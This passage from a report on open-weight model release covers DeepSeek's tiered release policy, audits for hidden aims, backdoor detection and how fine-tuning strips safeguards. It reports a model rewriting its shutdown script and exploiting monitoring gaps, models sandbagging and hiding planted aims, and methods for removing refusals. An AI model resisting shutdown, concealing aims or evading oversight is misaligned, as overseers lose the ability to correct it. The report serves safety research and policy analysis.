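Environment, threat source and capability together determine how much danger a release creates. A release is unacceptable when that danger exceeds what society can absorb, which depends on its resilience. Tse and colleagues give no formula for weighing these factors and recommend an overall judgment. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release now but acceptable later, for example once organizations are better protected against cyberattacks.

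Without a host's safeguards, a less capable model can do as much harm as a more capable hosted one, so Tse and colleagues set the triggers lower for open weights. They also distinguish four groups of users: ordinary people with ready-made tools, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and organizations with resources like those of an AI developer. Because ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has altered, a developer has to plan for what the most capable group could do. Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the triggers should be, and they think developers might raise them over time if outside researchers find and address threats.

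The assessment puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights because even altered versions would pose an acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages, gives access only to vetted people, or hosts the model while continuing to evaluate the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. Z.AI took a staged approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, and then Z.AI opened hosted access more widely. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

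### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek reaffirms its commitment to open weights in a 12-page policy summary, as 程 reported in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). The summary also sets out, for the first time, when the company would not publish them. DeepSeek assesses hosting and open release separately. Each also needs its own approval, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), so approval for hosting does not automatically qualify a model for open release.

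Evaluators test each model for cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. They ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to. This distinction matters more for loss of control than for misuse, because in misuse a malicious user supplies the intent.

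Before an open release, DeepSeek repeats the tests without the filters that run on its servers. In a recent test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews. Testing only the hosted version would have missed more than two-thirds of this behavior. Tse and colleagues had left loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, for lack of substantial evidence. The test is some evidence that it belongs there, although it covers one behavior of one model. Tse and colleagues also want developers to test what people could do by fine-tuning the model, which switching off the filters does not show.

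DeepSeek then assigns the model to a tier by comparing it with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading hosted models.

| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model but below the leading hosted models | Red-line analysis, safeguards that preferably still work after release, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
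| L3 | At or above the leading hosted models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk area and ignores overall rankings, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model that is unremarkable overall may still be the best in the world at one dangerous task. Reaching L3 in any area triggers the strictest conditions.

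For an L3 model, the risk remaining after safeguards must be below the red line by a margin that DeepSeek has recorded internally. The margin allows for errors in the risk estimate, which the company could not correct after releasing the weights. DeepSeek takes its red lines from the same general framework as Tse and colleagues, but its analysis uses only environment, threat source and capability, and leaves out societal resilience. The company does consider how open weights would help defenders.

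According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. They come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技 reported in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). The company has to publish a summary of the evaluation results with each model it releases, along with its reasons for releasing it.

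On December 4, a day after publication, DeepSeek's website no longer had the document, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). The news site showed the page before and after the removal, and worked from copies saved by users. ChinaTechNews described the policy a day later without mentioning the removal. By December 5 the press had apparently not reported an explanation or a new version, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek had abandoned the policy, was revising it or had only moved the file.

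### An example with three models

Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 out of 100 on a test of hacking ability and the best hosted model scores 80. Real cases would be less clear-cut, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgment and has no fixed numerical limits.

Model A scores 50, which puts it in L1. DeepSeek can publish its weights after the ordinary assessment.

Model B scores 70 and belongs in L2. DeepSeek may host it while specialists compare it with the red lines. The committee could then approve a staged release that starts with security companies, approve an immediate full release, or refuse release.

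Model C scores 85 and belongs in L3. Suppose the red line is enabling an unskilled person to shut down a power grid. If the model finds flaws in office software but fails at every step of an attack on a grid's control systems, DeepSeek might decide the model is far enough from the red line to publish the weights. If it succeeds at most of the steps, DeepSeek keeps the weights private but might still host the model.

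These scores measure only hacking. If Model A matched the leading hosted models in biology, DeepSeek would have to treat its weights as L3.

### What happens when a rival releases a model

Suppose a competitor publishes the weights of a model that scores 75. Model B now scores below the strongest open-weight model, so it drops from L2 to L1. DeepSeek can publish Model B without a red-line analysis or a committee vote, even though its capabilities have not changed. If another company then starts hosting a model that scores 90, Model C drops from L3 to L2.

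Let *x* be a model's ability in one risk area, *o* that of the strongest open-weight model and *f* that of the leading hosted model. The model is in L1 if *x* < *o*, in L2 if *o* ≤ *x* < *f*, and in L3 if *x* ≥ *f*. As AI improves, *o* and *f* rise, so an unchanged model can only move to a less strict tier. This could happen quickly, because open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones.

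The argument for such relative thresholds is that a release adds little risk if a stronger model is already available. The tiers also direct attention to the releases that matter most, since DeepSeek cannot raise the level of open-weight models in any risk area without a red-line analysis and committee approval. But a weaker model can still add risk if it is cheaper to run or easier to alter. The least cautious developer also lowers the requirements for everyone who uses such a rule. If a competitor published a model that had crossed a red line, DeepSeek could treat every weaker model as L1, even those that had also crossed the line. The ordinary assessment might still stop such a release, but it includes no red-line analysis.

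Absolute thresholds, such as red lines, depend on what a model could help people do, so they do not move when a competitor releases a model. But they are hard to define and measure. They can also keep a developer from publishing a model long after people can download an equivalent one, in which case the delay withholds some benefit from users and protects almost nobody. Tse and colleagues also let the threshold move, but mainly with society's ability to cope. A competitor's release would not by itself make Model B acceptable, though better-protected power grids might.

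DeepSeek combines the two approaches by using relative tiers to decide which models need a red-line analysis. It also records how much each release adds to the total risk, which could reveal a series of small increases. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers regularly review whether such increases require a different threshold. DeepSeek could close the remaining gap by extending red-line analysis to L1 models whenever the strongest open-weight model is near a red line.

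### Objections to the conditions

DeepSeek makes all these judgments itself, through a committee of employees, some of whom work on the products that a release would promote. Without fixed numbers, two careful groups could rate the same model differently. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

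The company partly addresses this by requiring the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases. It also commissioned Concordia AI's test, whose results were unflattering. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that a Chinese safety group found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions, but also that the model could disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring. Outside testers can therefore find and publicize problems, but the committee does not have to follow their advice. Concordia AI also helped write the red lines that DeepSeek uses, so it is not a fully independent judge of the policy.

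Once DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, anyone can repeat its tests and show that the company made a mistake, but by then it can't undo the release. If DeepSeek withholds the weights, outsiders can't check its reasons. An outside audit before the decision would help in both cases. Tse and colleagues recommend one for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and governments could require such audits.

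Supporters of open release worry more about what they will lose under the conditions. After DeepSeek published the policy, many developers feared that the company would stop releasing weights, according to 观察者网. ChinaTechNews expects that users abroad may get the company's best models only as hosted services, and that organizations that need a model on their own machines may have to use older or less capable ones. Researchers who study a model's internal calculations would have to wait for the weights. DeepSeek can reduce these losses by hosting a model while it reviews the weights, and Tse and colleagues suggest early access for vetted researchers. Neither measure helps organizations that have to keep their data in-house.

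Developers can also weaken a model's dangerous abilities before releasing its weights. Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they would reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models to make open release safer. Most users could then get the models without a long wait, but defenders who download them would also get weaker tools.

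## What inspecting the weights can and cannot show

Every plan for conditional release depends on examining the model before other people get it. Researchers can learn a lot this way, including things the developer would not welcome. But misuse also depends on who holds a copy and what they do to it.

### Kinds of inspection

Each method of inspection answers a different question.

| Kind of inspection | Question | How inspectors answer it |
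|---|---|---|
| Integrity check | Is this the file that the developer published? | They calculate a short code from the file and compare it with the developer's code, which would differ if anyone had changed a single weight |
| Interpretability | How does the model arrive at its answers? | They trace its internal calculations and match patterns in them to concepts |
| Audit for hidden aims | Does the model pursue something its developer did not intend? | They question it in many ways and study its internal activity |
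| Search for backdoors | Does a secret phrase switch on different behavior? | They look for traces of the phrase or the behavior in the weights or the output |
| Capability test | What can the model do? | They set it tasks or exam questions and score the results |

An integrity check is the simplest and most certain of these. It protects users from a file that someone has secretly altered, which is one reason Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls for such protection from development through deployment. But a stolen copy passes the check if no one has altered it.

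### Audits for hidden aims

Nobody knows what hidden aims an ordinary model has, so it is hard to tell whether an audit of one has worked. Researchers therefore train a model to have a hidden aim and see whether auditors can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to aim at reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One technique from the project was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned not to mention as an assistant.

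That audit involved one model and four teams, and people who know the answer cannot repeat it. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of human teams and tested 56 models, all versions of Meta's Llama 3.3. They planted one of 14 behaviors in each, such as constant flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Some versions learned the behavior from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each version not to admit the behavior, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

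The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Conversations recorded by another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A way of changing internal activity to make answers more honest | 22.3% |
| Replies that continue from opening words written by a helper model | 51.6% |
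| User messages that the model writes, from a helper model's varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Plain text that the model continues, from a helper model's varied prompts | 58.0% |

The three best tools use only the model's output. Tools that read or change internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training. They helped more in some cases. In one model, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation once in 16 attempts with chat alone, eight times with a tool that breaks internal activity into recognizable concepts, and 14 times with one that describes the activity in words.

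How the researchers trained the models affected the agent's success about as much as its tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group of models and 22.2% of the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group most resembles future frontier models.

These rates may overstate how well real audits would do, because the agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses, and because planting a behavior through narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than ordinary training. They may also be too low, because a more capable agent would probably use the tools better. Poorly made test models can also distort the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 models from a published collection and found that one interpretability tool improved most on the models whose general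 abilities had recovered most. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviors also help with ones that arise naturally.

For these reasons, an audit that finds nothing is only modest evidence that a model has no hidden aim. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden aim and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of hidden aims, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has one from 10% to about 4.5%. If it finds 22%, the chance falls only to about 8%. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common. Better tools for reading weights and internal activity would help, since they depend less on how the model answers.

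### Searches for backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase. An attacker can plant one by slipping examples into the training data. Ordinary testing will miss it unless a tester happens to use the trigger, but the backdoor is in the weights even when nothing triggers it.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows that some backdoors can be found without running the model. The method scores every token in the vocabulary using only the weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the highest-scoring token was part of the trigger. In eight further models, whose training included a penalty against this kind of detection, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although it still did at some places in the weights.

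In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) had a large language model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a much smaller model's weights. The backdoor made the small model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. The large model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It found none of 48 backdoors when fine-tuning had added small extra matrices instead of changing all the weights in the model's main layers. It found 41 of those 48 when it read a comparison of the small model's output before and after fine-tuning, which requires running the model.

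Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when backdoors are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 fine-tuned models on a website has a backdoor. At the rates Bulut measured, a scan of 100,000 models would find 85 of the 100 backdoored ones and raise about 2,200 false alarms.

Microsoft has also developed a scanner for open-weight models. It detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The scanner relies on models sometimes reproducing pieces of their training data unprompted. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only 1 of 512 unprompted texts had anything to do with it.

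*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains certain simple models can hide a backdoor that no efficient method will detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the work to networks with many layers. The proofs cover particular constructions and do not show how common such backdoors are, but they mean that a search that finds no backdoor cannot guarantee that the model has none.

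Searching a model for backdoors protects the person who downloads it from whoever trained it. Misuse is harm that the downloader does to other people, and researchers could not rule it out even if they found every backdoor and hidden aim. The weights can be copied, and they can be altered after inspection. A model with no hidden aims can also have dangerous knowledge and obey someone who wants to use it for harm.

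### Identical copies give identical findings

If a hospital and a fraudster hold identical copies of a model's weights, inspectors could learn exactly the same things from either copy. The weights do not include the holder's identity, so inspecting them cannot reveal it. Tests of the model's behavior have the same limit, as long as inspectors use the same questions and settings for both copies.

If the LLaMA files posted on 4chan in 2023 were exact copies of the ones Meta had sent to approved researchers, nobody could have told a leaked copy from an approved one by inspecting the weights. To find out who has a copy and what they plan to do with it, investigators need evidence from outside the model, such as download records, network logs or a suspect's messages.

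### A holder can change the weights

Inspectors examine a model as it is when they receive it, but someone with a copy can later fine-tune it into a different model that nobody else may ever see. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that developers can at most make this burdensome. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident.

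Inspectors can study the altered versions that people share online, but a criminal has no reason to share one. A finding about the original model, such as "this model refuses nearly all harmful requests", may therefore not hold for a criminal's altered copy.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called the Safety Gap, which is the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards removed and the same model as released. The paper estimates effective dangerous capability by multiplying the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects by its compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that it answers instead of refusing.

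A hypothetical model with a capability of 0.6 that complies with 5% of harmful requests has an effective dangerous capability of 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 as released. If someone removes its refusals and compliance rises to 95%, its effective dangerous capability becomes 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, which is 19 times as high. The Safety Gap is 0.57 − 0.03 = 0.54. The model's underlying capability is 0.6 in both cases.

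The developer of a more capable model, with a capability of 0.8, might train it to refuse more often, so that it complies with only 3.75% of harmful requests. As released, this model also scores 0.8 × 0.0375 = 0.03, so a test of the released versions would rate the two models as equally safe. Without refusals, the more capable model scores 0.76 and the other 0.57.

Dombrowski and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. As released, most of the Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful biology requests. After the researchers removed the safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95%. The models' accuracy on the hazardous subjects hardly changed. It ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, so removing the safeguards made more hazardous knowledge available from larger models. Only one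 of the two removal methods made answers to harmless questions noticeably worse.

Effective dangerous capability is a rough measure. The capability questions are harmless, and a model may do worse on the dangerous questions they stand in for. Each question has four choices, so a model that guessed at random would score about 0.25, and with 95% compliance its effective dangerous capability would be about 0.24. A high score also does not show that a person could carry out an attack with the model's help. These problems matter less when comparing a model before and after someone alters it, because they affect both scores.

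Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what developers had published by mid-2025 and found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed. A developer that tests only the released version measures the 0.03, but others can remove the safeguards and get the 0.57.

### The same knowledge serves defense and attack

Inspectors could ignore refusals and look only at what a model knows. They would then have to decide which knowledge is dangerous, but much of it has both good and bad uses. Hugging Face ran into this problem when hosted models refused to help it investigate the July 2026 attack.

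The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this point about AI safety in general in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Kapoor also led the work on marginal risk.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline. The harm is in the web page or attachment, which the criminal never has to show the model. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Similarly, most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about general biology. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

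*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that engineers in other fields traditionally judge whether a system is safe in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. A model with open weights has no fixed context of use to assess.

Bulut's experiment shows that even the verdict on a backdoor can depend on context. The reviewer received a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. The reviewer flagged 40 of the 47 models when the description left out the redirected web requests, but only one when it said that the customer had asked for the redirection, even though the weights were the same.

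*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (O'Keefe, 2024) argues that the essay goes too far. It says that safety measures sometimes belong in the model and sometimes elsewhere, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some output, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and that developers should train models to refuse to produce it. They had at first also listed sexual images made without a person's consent, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person consented. They still think it reasonable for developers to block all nude images.

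People sometimes use the argument to defend closed weights, but the paper that made it reached nearly the opposite conclusion. If most defenses against misuse have to be outside the model, it said, there "might not be a big difference" between the safety of open and closed releases. It recommended focusing on email filters, lists of malicious websites and similar protections at the places where attacks arrive. It did identify one possible advantage of closed models. A provider can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, which makes a criminal much easier to recognize than a single question does.

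Whether their conclusion holds depends on how good the outside defenses are. Email providers have had decades to improve their filters, and a phishing email that gets through does limited damage. Amodei worries that a defense against pandemic weapons could take years. For a threat of that kind, neither the model nor the outside defenses would stop the attack, so the same argument supports keeping the weights where a provider can monitor their use.

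### An aligned model also serves a thief

Many researchers hope to make AI safe by aligning it, and some audits test whether they have succeeded. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, defined an AI, A, as aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", and this definition is still in use. Christiano compared such an AI to a human assistant doing their best for H. The assistant may misunderstand instructions or lack the skill to carry them out and still count as aligned, because the definition concerns only what the assistant is trying to do.

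If an aligned model is one that tries to do what the person running it wants, then a stolen model can be aligned with the thief. Better alignment in this sense makes a stolen model more useful, because a thief would have trouble with a model that pursued its own aims. An audit that found no hidden aims would therefore reassure a thief as well as the developer.

A developer can instead train a model to follow some people and not others. Anthropic takes this approach in its document on how Claude models should behave. Anthropic writes that if someone has stolen Claude's weights, the people giving Claude instructions are "no longer legitimate", and Claude should act as Anthropic's official decision-making processes would want. It adds that accepting human correction does not mean obeying whoever has gained control of the weights. A model that behaved this way would not be aligned with the thief,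 so the claim that alignment helps thieves is true only if alignment means alignment with the user.

Training a model to resist anyone who steals it has two weaknesses. First, the model would have to recognize that it has been stolen, but theft doesn't change its weights and the thief controls all of its input, so the thief could imitate Anthropic's usual instructions. Second, if the model did resist, the thief could fine-tune it until it stopped. The training may still deter a thief who lacks the skill or patience to do either.

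### What inspection can do about misuse

Capability tests can reveal dangerous knowledge before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights. In the example above, such a test measures the 0.6, which stays the same when someone removes the refusals. Testers can learn that a model can help with a step of an attack without knowing who will use it. However, a test can miss an ability that a more skilled person would bring out. Some models may also deliberately underperform. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which auditors who could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify the ones that were doing this.

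If testers do find dangerous knowledge, the developer can try to remove it or train a new model without it, and then test again. One method is to filter texts on a dangerous subject out of the training data. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks in some experiments, but an attempt with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. One filtering system used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

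Removing knowledge from a model is the best answer to the problem that holders can change its weights. Someone with the weights can quickly undo a refusal because the knowledge is still there. If the model never had the knowledge, they have to find suitable data and train it in, which may take much more work. Suppose filtering lowers the illustrative model's capability from 0.6 to 0.3. Even at 95% compliance, its effective dangerous capability would be about 0.29 instead of 0.57. How long that advantage lasts depends on how easily others can teach the model what it missed.

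Inspection can also help trace a stolen copy. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents statistical tests of whether two models come from separate training runs. The tests compare patterns in the weights and internal activity that are unlikely to match by chance. They identified every related pair among 21 open-weight models (210 pairs), and they still worked after extensive fine-tuning. A developer that obtained a suspicious model could use the test results as evidence that someone had built it from stolen weights.

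To run this kind of test, investigators need the suspect model's weights. If the thief offers the model only as a hosted service, investigators have to rely on its output, and *TokenPrint* (2026) acknowledges that output alone cannot reliably establish exactly where a model came from. If the thief uses the model privately, investigators may have nothing to test. The test's reliability also depends on which feature it uses. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by the internal pattern behind its refusals. This fingerprint survived fine-tuning and merging with other models but was vulnerable to attacks that break the refusals, which someone planning misuse is likely to try.

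Tests of this kind show which model a copy descends from, but not who holds it. A developer could learn more by putting a different mark in each copy. Some methods, which *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) classes as watermarking, embed ownership information in a model in advance. If Meta had marked each researcher's copy of LLaMA differently, it might have been able to tell whose copy leaked. But the mark would identify the person who first received the copy, who might be the victim of a theft, and not the thousands who downloaded it later. Recipients who compared their copies might also find the marks and remove them.

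Finally, researchers can use what they learn about a model's internal activity to build detectors of misuse. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes detectors that, in controlled tests, used this activity to distinguish normal operation almost perfectly from the moment when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. A similar detector might recognize a user's request for help with a weapon. A provider could combine its warnings with the account's history, but the detector, like other filters, would work reliably only on a hosted model.

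### What would change the conclusion

The point about identical copies follows from what a copy is, so no experiment could refute it. The point about dual uses is weaker for knowledge that few legitimate users need, such as how to make a particular weapon. The point about alignment applies only to models that serve whoever runs them. The claim most open to refutation is that findings about the original provide little evidence about altered copies.

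To refute it, researchers would have to establish an upper limit on what someone holding the weights could achieve by changing them. Let *E*(*W*) be the effective dangerous capability of the original model, and let *M*(*b*) be the highest effective dangerous capability anyone could reach by altering *W* with a budget *b* of money, data and skill. A test of the released model measures only *E*(*W*). If researchers could show that *M*(*b*) stays acceptably low for any budget a realistic attacker might have, a developer could release the weights without knowing who would get them, at least with respect to that threat.

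Nobody can measure *M*(*b*) directly. When testers fine-tune a model to see how dangerous they can make it, they learn only that *M*(*b*) is at least as high as what they reached, because a better team might go further. Confidence that it is no higher would have to come from many failed attempts. It would be convincing if several skilled teams, each with the resources of a serious criminal group, could not restore an ability that the developer had removed, or could do so only with about the resources needed to get it some other way.

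Filtering training data is more likely to limit a model's ability to help with biological weapons than with hacking. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to beneficial ones. Their example is cybersecurity, where people find software flaws both to fix them and to exploit them. Removing this knowledge completely would make a model safer to release but of little use to people who defend computer systems.

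## Whether safeguards last once someone else holds the weights

Some safeguards take more work to undo than others. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the provider's filters, and can remove trained refusals with a little fine-tuning. Teaching a model something it never learned takes longer, but researchers have measured how much longer in small models only.

### Filters and refusals

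A hosted model's filters are separate programs, so a copy of the weights does not include them. A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone running the model can easily turn them off. According to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), publishing filters still has some value because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated users and give companies something to build into their own products.

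Refusals are trained into the weights, so every copy has them, but this training doesn't remove what the model knows. A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The developer then fine-tunes it on much less data to decline certain requests, which leaves that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities, and that a little more fine-tuning can bring hidden abilities back.

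OpenAI confirmed this with its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to stop refusing. It then refused almost no unsafe requests but did about as well as before on difficult science questions. The Safety Gap measures this kind of difference.

### How 21 open-weight models held up

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove. Papers that introduce these defenses often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, other researchers who tested the best defenses overcame them within several hundred training steps.

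*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested models and defenses under the same conditions. It covered 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of one Llama 3 model that other researchers had altered to resist tampering. The team tried nine kinds of tampering on each model. Most used harmful training examples, two used only harmless ones, and one changed the model's internal activity without changing its weights.

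For each combination of model and tampering, the team made 40 attempts and kept the one that did most to make the model give harmful answers. They counted an attempt only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, some altered models complied with harmful requests but had lost much of the ability that would make them useful to a criminal. One fell from 59% to 18% on the general test.

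The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. After the worst tampering, all 21 models scored above 0.74. Those with 7 or 8 billion weights and no added defense scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to alter. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful, but to a lesser degree.

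A defense called TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, did best, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But few people would choose to use the resulting model, because it scored only about 0.18 on the general test even before anyone tampered with it, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version. Some of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

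Another defense, CRL, changes how the model internally represents harmful requests. It kept the model's general ability but gave almost no protection against malicious tampering, with a worst score of 0.87. It did reduce accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, after which the defended model averaged 0.26 and the undefended one 0.35. CRL could therefore be useful to a company that wants to customize a model without weakening its refusals.

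Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves, each to three models. TAR lowered the average score after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two defenses cut the Llama models' general scores to less than 0.1, but the altered models still gave harmful answers. The defenses worked better against a much weaker form of tampering. Booster, which the team tuned for this case, lowered one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Defenses may therefore stop people who make little effort, even if they do not stop determined ones.

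A convincing but wrong answer can still get a high harmfulness score. A model that scores 0.9 will help with almost anything, but its advice may not work. Hossain and colleagues also tested only defenses that rely on refusals, not models that lack the dangerous knowledge.

### *Deep Ignorance*: leaving knowledge out of training

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model resists tampering better if it never learns the dangerous material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text per model. They trained one on all the text and the others on versions without documents on hazardous biology.

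To find these documents, the team had a language model list technical terms from 24,453 documents in a research collection on the subject. They then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of all documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, the milder filter sent flagged documents to a small classifier trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary text, and removed about 5% of all documents in that stage.

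The team used harmless multiple-choice questions on related biology to measure what the models had learned. The questions were easy to guess, since always choosing the longest answer got 46% right, so the team dropped those that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version of the test, where models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance.

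O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss of ability in common sense, reading comprehension or subjects outside biology. Their tests may miss subtler damage, and they acknowledge that removing so much text could affect a model in unpredictable ways.

They then compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training to scramble a model's internal activity on a harmful subject.

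| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | Held, with no gain in hazardous knowledge | Quickly stopped working |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology | Showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Gave way much sooner |
| A passage containing the answer, supplied with the question | Failed, since the model used the passage | Held, since the model made poor use of the passage |
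| Fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage | Failed | Failed |

AISI, which took part in the research, described filtering as over ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defenses added after training. Models with both safeguards did best overall, but even they failed when the researchers both fine-tuned them and supplied them with passages.

The team also rewrote the hazardous documents with errors and added them to the training text, hoping that false biology would protect the models further. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the false documents still made the models more familiar with the subject.

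The failure with supplied passages matters because many models can now search the web. A model can read a paper on a subject it knows nothing about and answer questions about that subject. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a model may add little, because a person who can find the paper can also read it. But a novice may not know which papers to look for or how to combine them. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model with expert knowledge may search better than one without it, as human experts do, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

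Even 10,000 steps is a modest barrier. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that running a few thousand more steps would cost little. They think good training data may be harder to get than computing power. The research collection and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and assembling truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise. But the researchers did not measure how much material an attacker would need, so the protection could be much stronger or weaker than the number of steps suggests.

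The models were also small, not trained to follow instructions, and weaker than other open models of their size. The team designed its own attacks, and a better attack might have recovered more.

### Unlearning

Filtering works only if the developer does it before training. If a model has already learned something dangerous, the developer can try to remove it through unlearning, which changes the weights so that the model performs badly on the subject but keeps its other abilities.

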